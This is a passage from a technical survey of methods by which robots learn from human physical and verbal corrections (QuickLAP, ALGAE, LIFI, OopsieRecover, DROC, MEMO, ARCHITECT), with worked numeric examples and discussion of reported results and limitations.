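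Language Only fell behind the full method when the remarks came from ordinary people. The rule suggests a reason. For a remark as vague as "Be careful" in the worked example, leaving out d reduces the change from 0.94 to about 0.02, so the car learns almost nothing. The full method falls back on the push and still learns something, though a little indiscriminately. GPT-4o could easily match the remarks of experts and simulated drivers to a feature, and the fallback made no difference with those remarks.

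### When the words and the hands disagree

Some participants said things like "move to the right lane". The command is clear, but no feature in the reward represents the right lane. The lane feature measures only how well the car keeps to the middle of whichever lane it is in. The driver might want the right lane because of a cone, a puddle or another car, and stating that reason would have been more useful than the command. According to *QuickLAP*, the method gives more weight to the push in such cases. That protects it from misreading the words, but it brings back the problem the words were supposed to solve, since the push raises or lowers every feature it happened to affect.

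Another participant pronounced "cone" as "coin". GPT-4o correctly interpreted the word as "cone" because its limited list of features included cones but no coins. In a kitchen with both a coin and an ice-cream cone on the table, the list would not settle which one the participant meant.

In a third case, a participant said "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. In the cone example, this makes d equal to −1. If the sentence is clear (v = 0.1, μ = 0.8), the cone weight changes by (−0.1 + 0.8) / 1.099, or about +0.64, and the car learns to keep more distance from cones despite the steering. But "stay away" doesn't name the obstacle, so the confidence is likely to be lower. If v = 1 and μ = 0.5, the change is (−1 + 0.5) / 1.99, or about −0.25, and the car learns to keep slightly less distance from cones. When the two signals conflict, the weight moves in the direction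 of the words only if μ is larger than v times the size of d.

The researchers report that the method avoided the large wrong change that learning from the push alone would have caused, but they did not systematically test contradictory corrections. The rule also cannot detect a contradiction, so it averages the two signals as if they agreed. A person who hears "stay away" from a driver heading straight for the cone would realise that either the words or the steering was a mistake, and might ask which.

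Words may deserve more weight than QuickLAP gives them when they conflict with the motion. In an eight-person study, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, and they concluded that a learner should treat corrective actions as soft guidance. Their participants were correcting robot arms, which are harder to control than a car, so drivers' corrections may well be better. QuickLAP's simulations could not show how it handles bad corrections, because the simulated driver's pushes were always ideal.

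### Choosing from a list that someone else wrote

QuickLAP's designers choose the features in advance, and GPT-4o must return one number for each, so users can select a feature with their words but cannot add a new one.

*QuickLAP* gives an example of what this leaves out. A driver who slows down near a construction site may be thinking of general safety, of the workers, or of a speed limit they believe applies there. Suppose the driver says "There are people working there". None of the six features concerns people on foot. GPT-4o would quite likely mark the cones, the nearest feature on its list, given the tolerance that turned "coin" into "cone". The car would then keep well away from cones around an empty hole and would learn nothing about workers who stand by the road without cones. If GPT-4o marked no feature, the car would learn nothing from the correction.

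A robot can sometimes tell that its list of features is too short. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) tested this on recordings of people pushing a robot arm. The researchers pretended that the robot knew only some of the features and estimated how well those features explained each push. They explained a push poorly when it was about a feature the robot lacked, and a robot that learned from such pushes anyway changed weights the person had not meant to correct. Bobu and colleagues use a check like this to decide when the robot should ask for a new feature. QuickLAP has no such check. In the construction example, turning away from the workers would also take the car away from the cones, so the known features might explain the turn well enough to hide the problem.

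### ALGAE: letting a language model propose the feature

A method called ALGAE can add features to the list. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a few features and a small number of human demonstrations. The robot works out the best path under its current reward. The system gives GPT-4o this path, the demonstrated path, a description of the task and the positions of the objects, and asks it to name one feature not yet on the list that explains what the person did better. GPT-4o then writes code that computes the feature from the robot's raw data. The robot learns new weights from the demonstrations and plans a new path. If that path is still too different from the demonstration, the process repeats with the longer list.

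One test task is nearly the mug example. A simulated arm carries a coffee cup across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it, and the demonstrations keep the cup away from the laptop. Distance to the laptop is a missing feature. After the learning phase, the researchers moved the laptop and scored paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). ALGAE scored 0.93. A system in which GPT-4o proposed all the features at the start, without comparing the two paths, scored 0.54, and one in which GPT-4o also set the weights scored 0.61. A random path scored 0.38.

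The advantage was smaller when the person's position mattered instead of the laptop's. After the person moved, ALGAE and the system that let GPT-4o set the weights both scored 0.53. In tests with two missing features, the laptop and the angle of the cup, ALGAE improved with each round. Its lead over the other systems grew on a real Spot robot, a four-legged machine with an arm, because without a pair of paths to compare, GPT-4o responded to the cluttered room by including the robot's distance to every object.

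ALGAE can handle missing features, which QuickLAP cannot, but the human never says anything, and the "language" in its name refers to the language model. The prompt tells GPT-4o to pick the most likely object if several could explain the difference, so when a laptop and a hand lie side by side, the system guesses based on what people usually care about. Peng and colleagues point out that the method works only if that guess agrees with what the person wanted. In the simulations, a program decided when to stop by comparing the paths on the true features, which a robot in somebody's home would not have.

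In this process, a sentence from the person such as "Mind her hand" would tell GPT-4o which of the two candidates to write code for. *QuickLAP* suggests future work on generating features as the robot goes along, using methods related to ALGAE. Generated features would not help with a puddle that the camera can't see, because the code can only compute a new feature from data the robot already has.

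### Guessing the reason and then saying it

Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*, have the robot infer the reason for an intervention. With their method, LIFI, a household robot that is interrupted by a person identifies a feature that explains the failure and adjusts its policy to fit. In an experiment with 48 people, each of whom saw only one version of the robot, the version with features performed better than one without them. People who saw the version with features also reported less workload and more trust, and found the robot more usable.

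Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues (2024) describe where the features came from in an earlier paper, *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions*. They had 13 people watch a Spot robot do four chores, such as loading a dishwasher and cutting play-dough with a real knife, and asked everyone who interrupted it why. The reasons came down to three features: the object's orientation, its position relative to other things and the robot's speed. They planned next to have people pick the feature from a menu after each interruption, and to train a network to predict that choice from the movements of the robot and the objects and the time of the interruption.

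The list of features is again fixed, but it comes from what a few people said rather than what the designers expected, and later users mostly don't have to explain themselves. The features are also much broader than QuickLAP's. "Position" would cover the laptop, the hand and the puddle, so the robot could predict the feature correctly and still get the object wrong.

The design assumes that everyone who interrupts in the same situation does so for the same reason. The mug over the laptop is a counterexample, because the same lift could have any of three reasons. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues expect people with different preferences to interrupt at different moments, which would let the timing carry some of the information. Their pilot casts some doubt on this, since many people waited until the robot had failed beyond repair, for example by sweeping all the pretend glass onto the floor. They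 planned to add a button for warning the robot without stopping it.

LIFI's robot replies to the person, which QuickLAP does not do. In the 2024 design, the robot announces its guess, for example "I think you interrupted because of" and then the feature, so the person can tell whether it has understood. *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios* (Botti, 2024) gives this as the main purpose, because people teaching robots at home need more feedback when something fails. If the car had replied "Further from the cone?" to the driver who said "stay away" and steered closer, the driver's answer would have shown at once which signal to believe. The 2024 plan also included a robot that deliberately announced and used the wrong feature. Comparing against this robot would separate the benefit of a correct guess from the benefit of merely seeming to listen, which comparing against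 a robot with no features cannot do.

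## A takeover and its description turned into a reusable rule: OopsieRecover

LIFI's robot guesses which of three broad features made a person interrupt it. With OopsieRecover, the person takes over, fixes the problem and describes in their own words what the correction was about. A vision-language model then writes a short program that specifies when the correction applies and what the robot should avoid. The program steers a frozen VLA on later attempts, including in other scenes.

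*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) includes the description "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". Suppose a robot tilts a mug as it lowers it, and a person takes over, levels the mug, sets it down and types that sentence. The sentence contains a command, an object and a condition, but no reason in the strict sense, since it doesn't mention that there is coffee in the mug. It does identify the mug's orientation as the problem, which "up" or "to the right" would not. Bahety and colleagues combine the sentence with the recorded motion because words alone don't specify how the robot should move.

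### Sentences as planning costs

Robots could turn corrections into costs before VLAs existed. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) used a planner, a program that searches for the movements with the lowest total cost. The cost was mainly the distance to the goal, plus penalties for collisions and for reaching joint limits. The planner could get stuck behind an object when the way around it first led away from the goal. It failed on 6.4% of the simulated problems.

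A person could then type a correction such as "go to the left of the bleach". One neural network took the sentence, an overhead image and the robot's position, and produced a map with a cost for every position, which the planner added to its own costs. Another network produced a mask over that map. For corrections like "stay away" or "go slower", the mask covered the whole map, and the planner kept the new cost permanently. For corrections that named a place to go, the mask covered only a path to that place, and the planner set aside its original goal until the robot got there.

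One sentence was enough to solve 81% of the problems the planner had failed, and a second sentence raised this to 93%. In a harder test, where the sentence was the only description of the goal, "stay away" instructions succeeded 95% of the time, but "left of" instructions succeeded only 45% of the time and "behind" instructions 20%. When two objects matched the sentence, the map showed a path to each.

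These costs followed the wording closely, which is a weakness when the wording omits the reason. In one demonstration, the robot passed dangerously close to fragile glass containers. The correction was "go through the bottom of spam", referring to a nearby tin, and the arm took a safe route. If someone moved the glass to the other side of the tin, the same cost could send the arm towards it. A "stay away" cost also had no condition, so it would still apply if a later step required the robot to reach for the object it was avoiding.

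OopsieRecover adds a condition to each cost and can use a recording of a takeover to check whether the cost makes sense.

### What the system keeps from a takeover

The system records three stretches of the attempt:

- a fixed number of steps under the VLA's control just before the takeover, as evidence of what went wrong
- the steps under the person's control, as an example of something better
- the same fixed number of steps after the person hands back control, if the attempt continues

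HG-DAgger trains only on the person's steps. For the tilted mug, that leaves out the part where the mug was tilting.

The person also provides two pieces of text, the free-form description and a correction type. One type in the experiments is "avoid colliding with the steam handle". The system groups takeovers by type and writes one rule for each group, so the person decides which takeovers have the same cause. The grouping can be as informative as the description. Suppose someone lifts the mug over a laptop twice, once with a colleague's hand beside it and once without, and gives both lifts the same type. A rule about hands can't explain the second lift, so the shared type rules it out even if both descriptions only say "higher".

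### From the description to a rule

The vision-language model first receives the task instruction, the description and the image from the start of the stretch before the takeover. It names the things the correction concerns and marks a point on each. These can be whole objects, parts, regions or single spots, such as the nozzle of a coffee machine. For the mug, they might be the rim, the base and the plate. A segmentation program then finds the region around each point, and depth data turn its pixels into 3D points. The system follows each region through the recording.

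To write the rule, the model receives the description, the task instruction, the names of the regions and the path that the centre of each region took before and during the takeover. The choice of regions matters because the paths track only their centres. If a mug tips about its middle, its centre barely moves, so a single region covering the whole mug would show almost none of the tilt. The paths show the tilt if the model has marked the rim and the base as separate regions.

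The rule has the form

cost = gate × (correction + λ × task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, the task term keeps the robot working towards its goal, and λ sets the balance between them. For the mug, the gate might be 1 when the base is within 10 cm of the plate. The correction term could be the tilt in degrees and the task term the remaining distance to the plate in centimetres. The gate comes from "when placing it on the plate" and the correction term from "upright". The sentence contains no numbers, so the model has to choose the 10 cm threshold.

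The rule depends only on positions and shapes, so it can't account for contact forces or anything the sensors miss, such as the clear puddle beside the laptop. If a person cared about the mug only because it was full, the robot would still keep empty mugs just as level. This does no harm here, because the condition limits the rule to plates, so the robot can still put the mug upside down in a dishwasher.

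### How the system sets the threshold

The rule measures tilt but doesn't specify how much tilt is too much. The system takes that number from the recording instead of leaving it to the model. It multiplies the gate by the correction term to get a score for each step. The threshold is the lowest score in the pre-takeover stretch, counting only the steps where the gate is 1. Here is the mug with invented numbers:

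| Five steps | Tilt in degrees | Score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA, before the takeover | 2, 3, 6, 12, 20 | 0, 0, 6, 12, 20 | 7.6 |
| Person in control | 15, 8, 3, 1, 0 | 15, 8, 3, 1, 0 | 5.4 |
| VLA, afterwards | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

The gate was off in the first two steps because the mug was too far from the plate, so the threshold is 6 degrees. Bahety and colleagues assume that the person intervened because the mug reached this threshold. But the person in the example watched the mug pass 6 and 12 degrees and took over at 20. Reaction time may explain part of the gap, but the person could still have been willing to accept 6 degrees.

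Data from real takeovers suggest that this will be common. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm. They trained one model on the assumption that, in the person's view, the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the takeover, and another on the assumption that it improved up to a peak and then got worse. The steady-decline model predicted the time left before a takeover better, with an average error of about a second. If behaviour usually declines this way, the lowest score will tend to come from early in the stretch, when the person was still content to watch. The evidence is indirect because the models were based on the robot's motion towards its goal, not on faults such as tilt.

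An exact limit may also be hard to get from the timing of a takeover. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) tested three uses of that timing. The timing helped to identify the features of a robot's motion that prompt corrections and to infer the person's goal quickly. The researchers report no such improvement in learning more precise constraints, the use closest to setting a threshold.

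When several takeovers share a type, the system uses their lowest score, so that the rule would have reacted every time. Each extra takeover can therefore lower a given rule's threshold but never raise it. In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues also learned a threshold from takeovers, for the learner's uncertainty. They averaged the values at the moment of takeover over the most recent quarter of the log, which makes the threshold less sensitive to one nervous supervisor.

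A low threshold makes the system steer more often than necessary. The calibration doesn't use any periods in which the person was satisfied, so it can't estimate false alarms. If the gate had switched on while the mug was level, the threshold would be 0, and any tilt near a plate would trigger steering.

### What the two checks can catch

The system tests each proposed rule against the recording before using it. The ranking check requires the average score before the takeover to be higher than the average while the person was in control and, if the recording continues past that point, the average afterwards. The trigger check requires the highest score before the takeover to exceed the threshold. The mug rule passes both. Its average before the takeover is 7.6, compared with 5.4 and 0.2 in the two later stretches, and its highest score before the takeover is 20, above the threshold of 6.

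The trigger check is weak because it compares the highest score with a threshold that is the lowest score from the same steps. With a single takeover, it fails only if the gate was never on before the takeover or the score was identical at every step where the gate was on. The check therefore mainly catches rules whose condition never held, such as one that applies only when the mug is touching a saucer. It doesn't test whether the threshold is sensible.

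The ranking check catches more. Suppose the model had proposed keeping the mug at least 12 cm above the plate, because the person lifted the mug while levelling it. That rule's score would be highest once the mug was on the plate, so the stretch after the takeover would rule it out. But if the person also moved the mug over the middle of the plate while levelling it, a rule to keep it centred would score high before the takeover and low afterwards, and would pass both checks. Neither check uses the person's words, so the description should be what stops the model from proposing the centring rule at all.

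The ranking check can also reject a good rule. If the gate came on only when the mug was within 2 cm of the plate, the scores before the takeover might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20, with an average of 4. The person's average is higher, at 5.4, because they started with a badly tilted mug and needed time to level it. The rule would fail the check even though it measures what the person cared about.

After a failed check, the model receives the evidence and decides whether to change the gate, the correction term or both. It can adjust the numbers, the logic or both. When several takeovers share a type, the rule has to pass for every one of them. If no version passes within a limited number of rounds, the system keeps the last one, so a rule can go into use after failing its checks. Bahety and colleagues also note that a rule that passes fits the recordings but may not capture what the person meant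 in every situation.

### Choosing among the VLA's own actions

In a new kitchen, the vision-language model has to find the rim, the base and the plate again. It receives the earlier images with the points marked on them and places matching points in the new image. The system tracks these regions while the VLA runs, and steering begins when the score exceeds the threshold.

The VLA then generates several candidate movements, each a short sequence of actions. Another model predicts where each candidate would move the marked points. The system adds up the rule's cost over the predicted steps, giving later steps less weight, and the robot carries out the candidate with the lowest total. The system can also add simple movements in fixed directions to the VLA's candidates. If several rules apply at once, it uses a weighted sum of their costs.

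In this invented example, each candidate has three steps, λ is 0.5, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

| Candidate | Tilt in degrees | Distance to plate in cm | Total, tilt only | Total, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the mug, still tilting | 12, 15, 18 | 6, 3, 0 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Level the mug while lowering it | 9, 5, 1 | 6, 3, 0 | 14.3 | 18.7 |
| Level the mug and hover | 8, 3, 0 | 8, 8, 8 | 10.7 | 21.5 |

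If only tilt counted, hovering would be the best choice and the mug would never reach the plate. With the task term included, the best choice is to level the mug while lowering it, for a total of 12 + 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.81 × 1 ≈ 18.7.

The formula has a loophole because the gate also multiplies the task term. If a fourth candidate lifted the mug more than 10 cm above the plate after one step, the gate would switch off and the remaining steps would add nothing to the candidate's total. If the first step added 14.5, this candidate would beat all three in the table. This may rarely matter, since the VLA's candidates usually head for the plate, but adding an upward movement to the candidates would make the problem more likely.

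This kind of steering keeps the robot close to movements the VLA has already learned, but it can't help the robot recover if none of the candidates would fix the problem. CorrectVLA's added pushes don't have that limit.

### Results in old and new scenes

Bahety and colleagues tested the method on three simulated kitchen tasks involving a coffee mug, a blender lid and a kettle. They gave 5 to 8 corrections per task, one at a time, with the rules from earlier corrections already steering the robot. On a physical arm, they gave 3 to 6 corrections for each of three tasks: putting down a croffle (a croissant waffle), loading a coffee pod and shelving an item. The VLA was a version of π0.5 in both cases.

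| Difficulty level | Test conditions | Simulation, success rate | Physical arm, task progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same starting state as the corrections | Best or tied for best | Significantly best |
| 1 | Same scene, objects in new positions | Significantly best | Tied with the uncorrected VLA |
| 2 | New scene, objects in new positions | Significantly best | Significantly best |

The main comparison was a variant of HG-DAgger that retrained π0.5 on the same takeovers. In simulation, it raised success by 40% at level 0, but the gain did not carry over to levels 1 and 2, as one would expect if the robot had learned a movement for one layout.

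On the physical arm, OopsieRecover averaged 61.0% task progress and the next-best system averaged 35.1%, with 20 attempts per evaluation. Task progress is the share of a task's stages that the robot completed, not the share of attempts it finished. The 35.1% comes from a competing system, so it doesn't show how the same robot performed before the corrections.

A separate experiment on the coffee-mug task measured how quickly the robot improved with more corrections. OopsieRecover succeeded in 84% of 25 held-out scenes after 8 corrections, and further corrections, up to 30, made little difference. The HG-DAgger variant reached 28%, but it is unclear how many corrections this took. The text gives the same number as for OopsieRecover, while a figure caption gives three times as many. It can't have been exactly 8, because the variant received its corrections in batches of ten. The 28% therefore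 reflects between 10 and 30 corrections, and OopsieRecover did far better in either case.

The most direct test of a rule used a single takeover with the type "avoid colliding with the steam handle". In ten new simulated scenes, the researchers steered the arm towards the handle by remote control. The rule triggered and the robot avoided the collision in all ten. Even if the true success rate were 74%, ten successes out of ten would happen about one time in twenty. The test included no scenes in which the arm was safe, so it couldn't show whether a low threshold causes unnecessary steering.

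### Did the words cause the gain?

Bahety and colleagues did not run OopsieRecover without the description, so their results can't show how much the words contributed. The HG-DAgger variant lacked the description and the correction type, but it also differed in other ways. It changed the VLA's weights, which is hard to do well with 5 to 8 examples, whatever they contain. It had no three-dimensional points and did not compare candidate movements before acting. In simulation, OopsieRecover predicted the outcome of each candidate with the simulator's own physics, so its predictions were unusually accurate. Any of these could explain part of the difference in results.

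*VLS* (2026) also steers a frozen policy with scoring functions from a vision-language model, but it bases them on the task description and uses no human corrections. It did poorly in the same simulated tests, with failures such as collisions, so the corrections seem to have added something that the task description lacked. The comparison doesn't show which part of a correction mattered: the recording, the description or the type. *VLS* also steers differently, by adjusting the actions while the policy is generating them, which may explain some of the difference in results.

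The researchers' version of OLAF, Liu and colleagues' system for relabeling a robot's mistakes using verbal corrections, generally did worse than the HG-DAgger variant. They attribute this to inaccurate action choices by the vision-language model. A verbal correction can therefore be less useful than the takeover alone if the system translates it into the wrong actions.

A cleaner test would leave the description blank, replace the type with a number and keep everything else the same. The model would still have the task instruction, the image and the paths of the regions. From these it could probably work out that a tilting mug should be upright. The description should matter more when the obvious guess is wrong, as ALGAE's guess could be when a laptop and a hand are side by side. Giving the model a description from a different takeover would show how far it follows the words when they conflict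 with the recording. *QuickLAP* comes closer to a clean test, because its motion-only version uses almost the same update rule.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the language from their system, success fell from 69% to 4%. In that test, however, the sentence was the robot's only information about where to go. The result shows that the network used the sentence, but it doesn't show that a sentence adds much when a takeover is also available.

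A better example comes from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), in which a small trained network adjusts the movements of a frozen robot policy after a failure. Its inputs include a corrective instruction, the positions of the objects, the history of the attempt and the movement that the policy currently proposes. In 120 simulated episodes, the policy alone succeeded 61 times, the full system 70 times, and the system without the corrective instruction, but with the task text and the positions, 63 times. Most of the gain disappeared without the instruction, although a difference of seven episodes could easily be due to chance. The instructions came from a vision-language model that had diagnosed the failure, so the test couldn't measure the benefit of anything a person might describe that the cameras missed.

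The same researchers tried putting the corrective advice in the frozen policy's instruction instead of giving it to the small network. In the episodes where the system detected a problem, the robot recovered physically from 46.3% of failures, compared with 54.9% when the small network used the advice. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of failures, but they suggest that the value of a sentence depends on how the system uses it. Removing the description from OopsieRecover would therefore measure how much the words help that method, and another method might benefit more or less from the same sentence.

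## Corrections stored as robot skills: DROC and ARCHITECT

OopsieRecover stores a correction as a cost that steers a VLA. In DROC (2023) and ARCHITECT (2026), which have no VLA, a language model writes the program that controls the robot, rewrites it after a correction, and saves text or code for later tasks. A person can read this text or code and check whether it still includes the reason for the correction.

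### Planning errors and movement errors

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) presents DROC (Distillation and Retrieval of Online Corrections). In its main example, a person asks a robot arm to put the scissors in the top drawer. GPT-4 splits the task into steps and writes a short program for each. The drawer is closed and the arm has only one gripper, but the arm goes for the scissors first, so the person says "You should open the drawer first". The arm then misses the drawer handle, and the person says "Move a little bit to the right" and then "a bit more".

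GPT-4 sorts each correction before acting on it. If it judges that the plan was wrong, it writes a new one from the correction, the current step and the original plan. If the movement was wrong, it rewrites the program for that step. Some corrections, such as "a bit more", make sense only in light of earlier exchanges, and LILAC could not follow them. GPT-4 therefore decides first whether the correction depends on the last exchange ("Keep going"), the initial one ("Now you can continue") or neither ("Move right a little bit"), and it receives only that part of the history.

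People usually gave directions relative to the object, so GPT-4 also has to choose a frame of reference. When the robot is opening a drawer, "move forward a bit" means move towards the drawer. GPT-4 scales "a bit" to the size of the object, whereas CorrectVLA uses the same range for every object.

When a step or plan is finished, GPT-4 reads the log, identifies the kinds of knowledge that might be useful again, and then extracts their values. From the scissors task it would keep a constraint for the planner (the robot can grasp only one thing at a time) and parameters for the movement, such as where to grip the handle and how far to pull. The two remarks about moving right become one grasp position.

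For a new task, GPT-4 searches the names of earlier tasks for ones in the same category. "Pick up the spoon" matches "Pick up the scissors" but not "Open the top drawer". The system then chooses the match whose object looks most similar, because a drawer with a horizontal handle needs a different grasp from one with a knob. Facts about the robot and the user's preferences can apply to any task.

### How many corrections DROC saved

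Three of the researchers corrected a physical robot arm. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats each correction as a new instruction and stores nothing. By the third round, DROC needed few or none. The project page, *DROC* (Zha, Cui and colleagues), gives examples of how many fewer corrections the second of two related tasks took.

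| First task | Second task | Corrections saved |
|---|---|---|
| Open the top white drawer | Open the same drawer in a new place | 5 |
| Pick up a pen | Pick up a spoon | 1 |
| Put black scissors in the white drawer | Put blue tape in the grey drawer | 9 |
| Put red scissors in the top white drawer | Put black scissors in the middle white drawer | 10 |

For planning errors, the second task needed 0 to 0.67 corrections on average, compared with 1 to 1.5 for a version that reused saved plans without distilling them. Each scenario had only three trials.

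These numbers measure how much effort DROC saved, and a stored grasp position can save effort without any record of why the person corrected the robot. The planning notes come closer to recording reasons. DROC learned "Robot only has one hand" while heating milk, and the note helped when the robot had to slice a carrot. It learned "White shelf is full" in a task with a book, and that note helped in a task with a DVD. The first note will always be true, but the second stops being true when somebody takes a book off the shelf. DROC updates its record of the scene after its own actions and after corrections, so it would probably miss this change and keep avoiding the shelf.

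A later system, MEMO, also rewrites each correction in more general terms. *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills* (Christie, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "you hit the table while you were moving", which contains a reason but no command. A language model may turn it into advice to stay a safe height above the table. MEMO also drops coordinates, so an instruction to grab the handle at a particular position becomes "move to the door handle". It merges similar notes and removes those that contradict code that worked.

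On a physical arm, MEMO succeeded in 88% of attempts at five new tasks, compared with 60% for a DROC variant that had the same 224 corrections from 20 people. MEMO still reached 84% without the merging step, so its general notes and saved code probably account for most of the lead. Merging mattered much more in simulation, partly because it removed notes that the robot would otherwise have retrieved for the wrong task.

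### ARCHITECT: a correction becomes a skill file

In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for a robot arm. The model can call tools that find objects, propose grasps, plan movements, read the arm's state and answer questions about the camera image. When an attempt fails, a person says what went wrong in ordinary words. The model also receives an execution trace, a record of what the program did, which helps it find the line the correction refers to. It then rewrites the program and saves a skill, a short text with example code, similar to the instruction files that software agents read.

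One published skill came from a correction about a box of pasta. The person told the robot to "keep moving down until the pasta box is touching the shelf", not to let go so high that the box would fall, and not to finish while still holding it. The skill that the model wrote has three parts:

- **When to use it:** when placing any held object on a surface whose exact height is uncertain.
- **How:** move above the surface, lower the arm by up to 25 cm until it meets a force of 5 newtons, open the gripper, and move away.
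- **What to watch for:** if the gripper opens before contact, the object will fall.

The skill keeps the reason for the correction. The model also widened the correction from a pasta box to any object and from a shelf to any surface, and it supplied all the numbers, since the person gave none. The person said "touching the shelf", but the code stops at any sufficiently firm contact, so if the box came down on a jar, the arm would release the box there, though the skill recommends checking the result with the camera.

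ARCHITECT puts every stored skill into the model's context before writing a program, so it has no retrieval step that could miss the right one. This may work less well as the library grows, because MEMO's trouble with irrelevant notes suggests that extra advice can do harm.

### Six people, two tasks

In the human evaluation, six people each worked with the robot under six conditions, which varied whether they could give corrections and whether the robot had a skill library. The first task was to place a cup upright on a table, and the second a pasta box upright on a shelf.

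| Measure | Empty library | Library from the participant's earlier session |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections requested per trial (mean) | 4.67 | 0.83 |
| Success on the second task, with no corrections allowed | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The fall in requests was statistically significant (p = 0.036), and three of the six participants never had to correct the robot once it had their skills. The robot asked for a correction only when a vision model that checked each stage of the task reported a failure. If the model mistook a failure for a success, the person had no chance to object, so the count of requests may leave out some mistakes.

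The transfer between tasks is encouraging but narrow. Chen and colleagues chose the two tasks because they fail in similar ways. The object can slip, hit something on the way up or fall over when the robot puts it down. The robot succeeded on the second task for all three people who had given two or more corrections on the first, but for only one of the three who had given a single correction. They take this as a sign that more corrections make a more general library. Luck may also matter, because the system's proposed grasps vary in quality. If the first grasp happened to work, the person had no reason to explain how to hold the object, so the library contained nothing about it.

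### Human corrections against model corrections

Chen and colleagues also replaced the person with a vision-language model that wrote the corrections. In the human version, an expert corrected up to five attempts at each task, and the researchers then ran the final program ten times.

| Task | Model corrections | Human corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 80% | 80% |
| Block into basket | 70% | 70% |
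| Baseball into bucket | 40% | 100% |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 0% | 80% |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 0% | 70% |
| Close a drawer | 40% | 90% |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 70% | 80% |
| Uncover a banana and put it on a plate | 0% | 80% |

Overall, the programs succeeded in 65 of 80 attempts after human corrections and 30 of 80 after model corrections. On the two simplest tasks, both versions did equally well, and the VLA π0.5 did better than either.

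*Growing with Your Embodied Agent* (Meng, Fest and colleagues, 2025) also turns corrections into stored functions. The success rate on long building tasks was 93% with human feedback and 77% with feedback from a language model, partly because models accepted bad results. In one comparison system, a model approved a Jenga tower whose blocks all pointed the same way.

Chen and colleagues attribute part of their gap to two kinds of failure that a person can diagnose more easily. In one, the robot's depth estimate is wrong and the gripper releases an object too far above a surface. In the other, the correction draws on physical knowledge that a camera image does not show, such as "close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip". They do not report how often such corrections came up. The largest gaps are in tasks with several steps or many objects, where other mistakes are at least as likely,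 so these examples probably explain only some of the difference.

The robot measures height, but badly, so the depth error is not quite a case of an unobserved feature. Contact is closer to a missing feature, because the arm can detect it but the first program never used it. In the pasta-box correction, the person told the robot to use contact. After that, the robot could find the shelf's height by touch each time, without being told.

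The baseball's slipperiness is a better example of an unobserved feature, since no camera measures friction directly. A picture still provides some evidence, because a model that recognises a baseball may know that baseballs are smooth and round. *PhysVGGT* (2026) estimates friction and mass from a single image, then computes the smallest safe grip force as F = mg/(2μ), where m is the mass, g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. For a 150-gram ball with μ = 0.5, this gives about 1.5 newtons. If water halves the friction coefficient, the ball needs about 2.9 newtons. A thin film of water may not show in the image, but a person who has just washed the ball knows it is wet.

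Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this missing information matters in *TouchBench*. They recorded people handling objects while wearing a head-mounted camera and a pressure-sensing glove, and asked models to compare pairs of clips, for example to say which bottle held more liquid. Four models averaged 66.4% when the answer was visible and 49.8% when it was hidden, as with an opaque bottle. Guessing gives 50%. Claude Opus 5, a later model than the one ARCHITECT used, scored 48.7% on the hidden comparisons.

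Adding a text summary of the glove's readings raised the average score on hidden properties to 62.9%. The models could therefore reason about touch to some extent when given the data in words, which suggests that a person's remark could help in the same way. Training on video alone also raised one model to 67.4%, probably because it learned indirect visual signs of those properties. The benchmark did not test slipperiness, and some of its hidden properties are easier to guess from appearance than others.

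### The baseball correction in both systems

Chen and colleagues do not publish a skill for the baseball, so this example is a reconstruction based on how the two systems work. Suppose the ball has just shot out of the gripper, and the person says, "Close the gripper slowly so the baseball doesn't slip."

DROC would probably class this as a movement error that does not depend on earlier exchanges. GPT-4 would then try to rewrite the program, but the sample program published with DROC closes the gripper with a command that takes no speed. The word "slowly" would have nothing to act on. Suppose someone adds a speed setting and GPT-4 lowers it from 200 to 40. The distilled note would then probably look like this:

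- **Task:** pick up the baseball
- **Task-related knowledge:** closing speed
- **Value:** 40

DROC keeps the changed number but not the reason for the change. The prompt allows GPT-4 to add "because it slips", but the movement-level knowledge Zha and colleagues describe consists of parameters and information such as an object's label and appearance. Retrieval makes the loss worse because objects that look alike may not be equally slippery. A white foam ball looks like a baseball, so the robot would close its gripper slowly on it unnecessarily. A wet glass bottle looks quite different from a baseball, so the robot would probably use a speed learned from something else. In the first version of their paper, Zha and colleagues acknowledged that accurate retrieval sometimes needs an object's physical properties.

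If GPT-4 instead classed the remark as a planning matter, DROC might store a sentence such as "baseballs are slippery". DROC would then keep the reason, but in the notes for the planner, which orders the steps and does not set the gripper's speed.

ARCHITECT's gripper command already has optional speed and force settings. Its model could store only the lower speed, but the pasta-box skill suggests it would write something broader, such as "Close slowly on smooth or round objects, which can slip out of the gripper." This would keep both the reason and the change, and it would be in the model's context when the robot reaches for the wet bottle.

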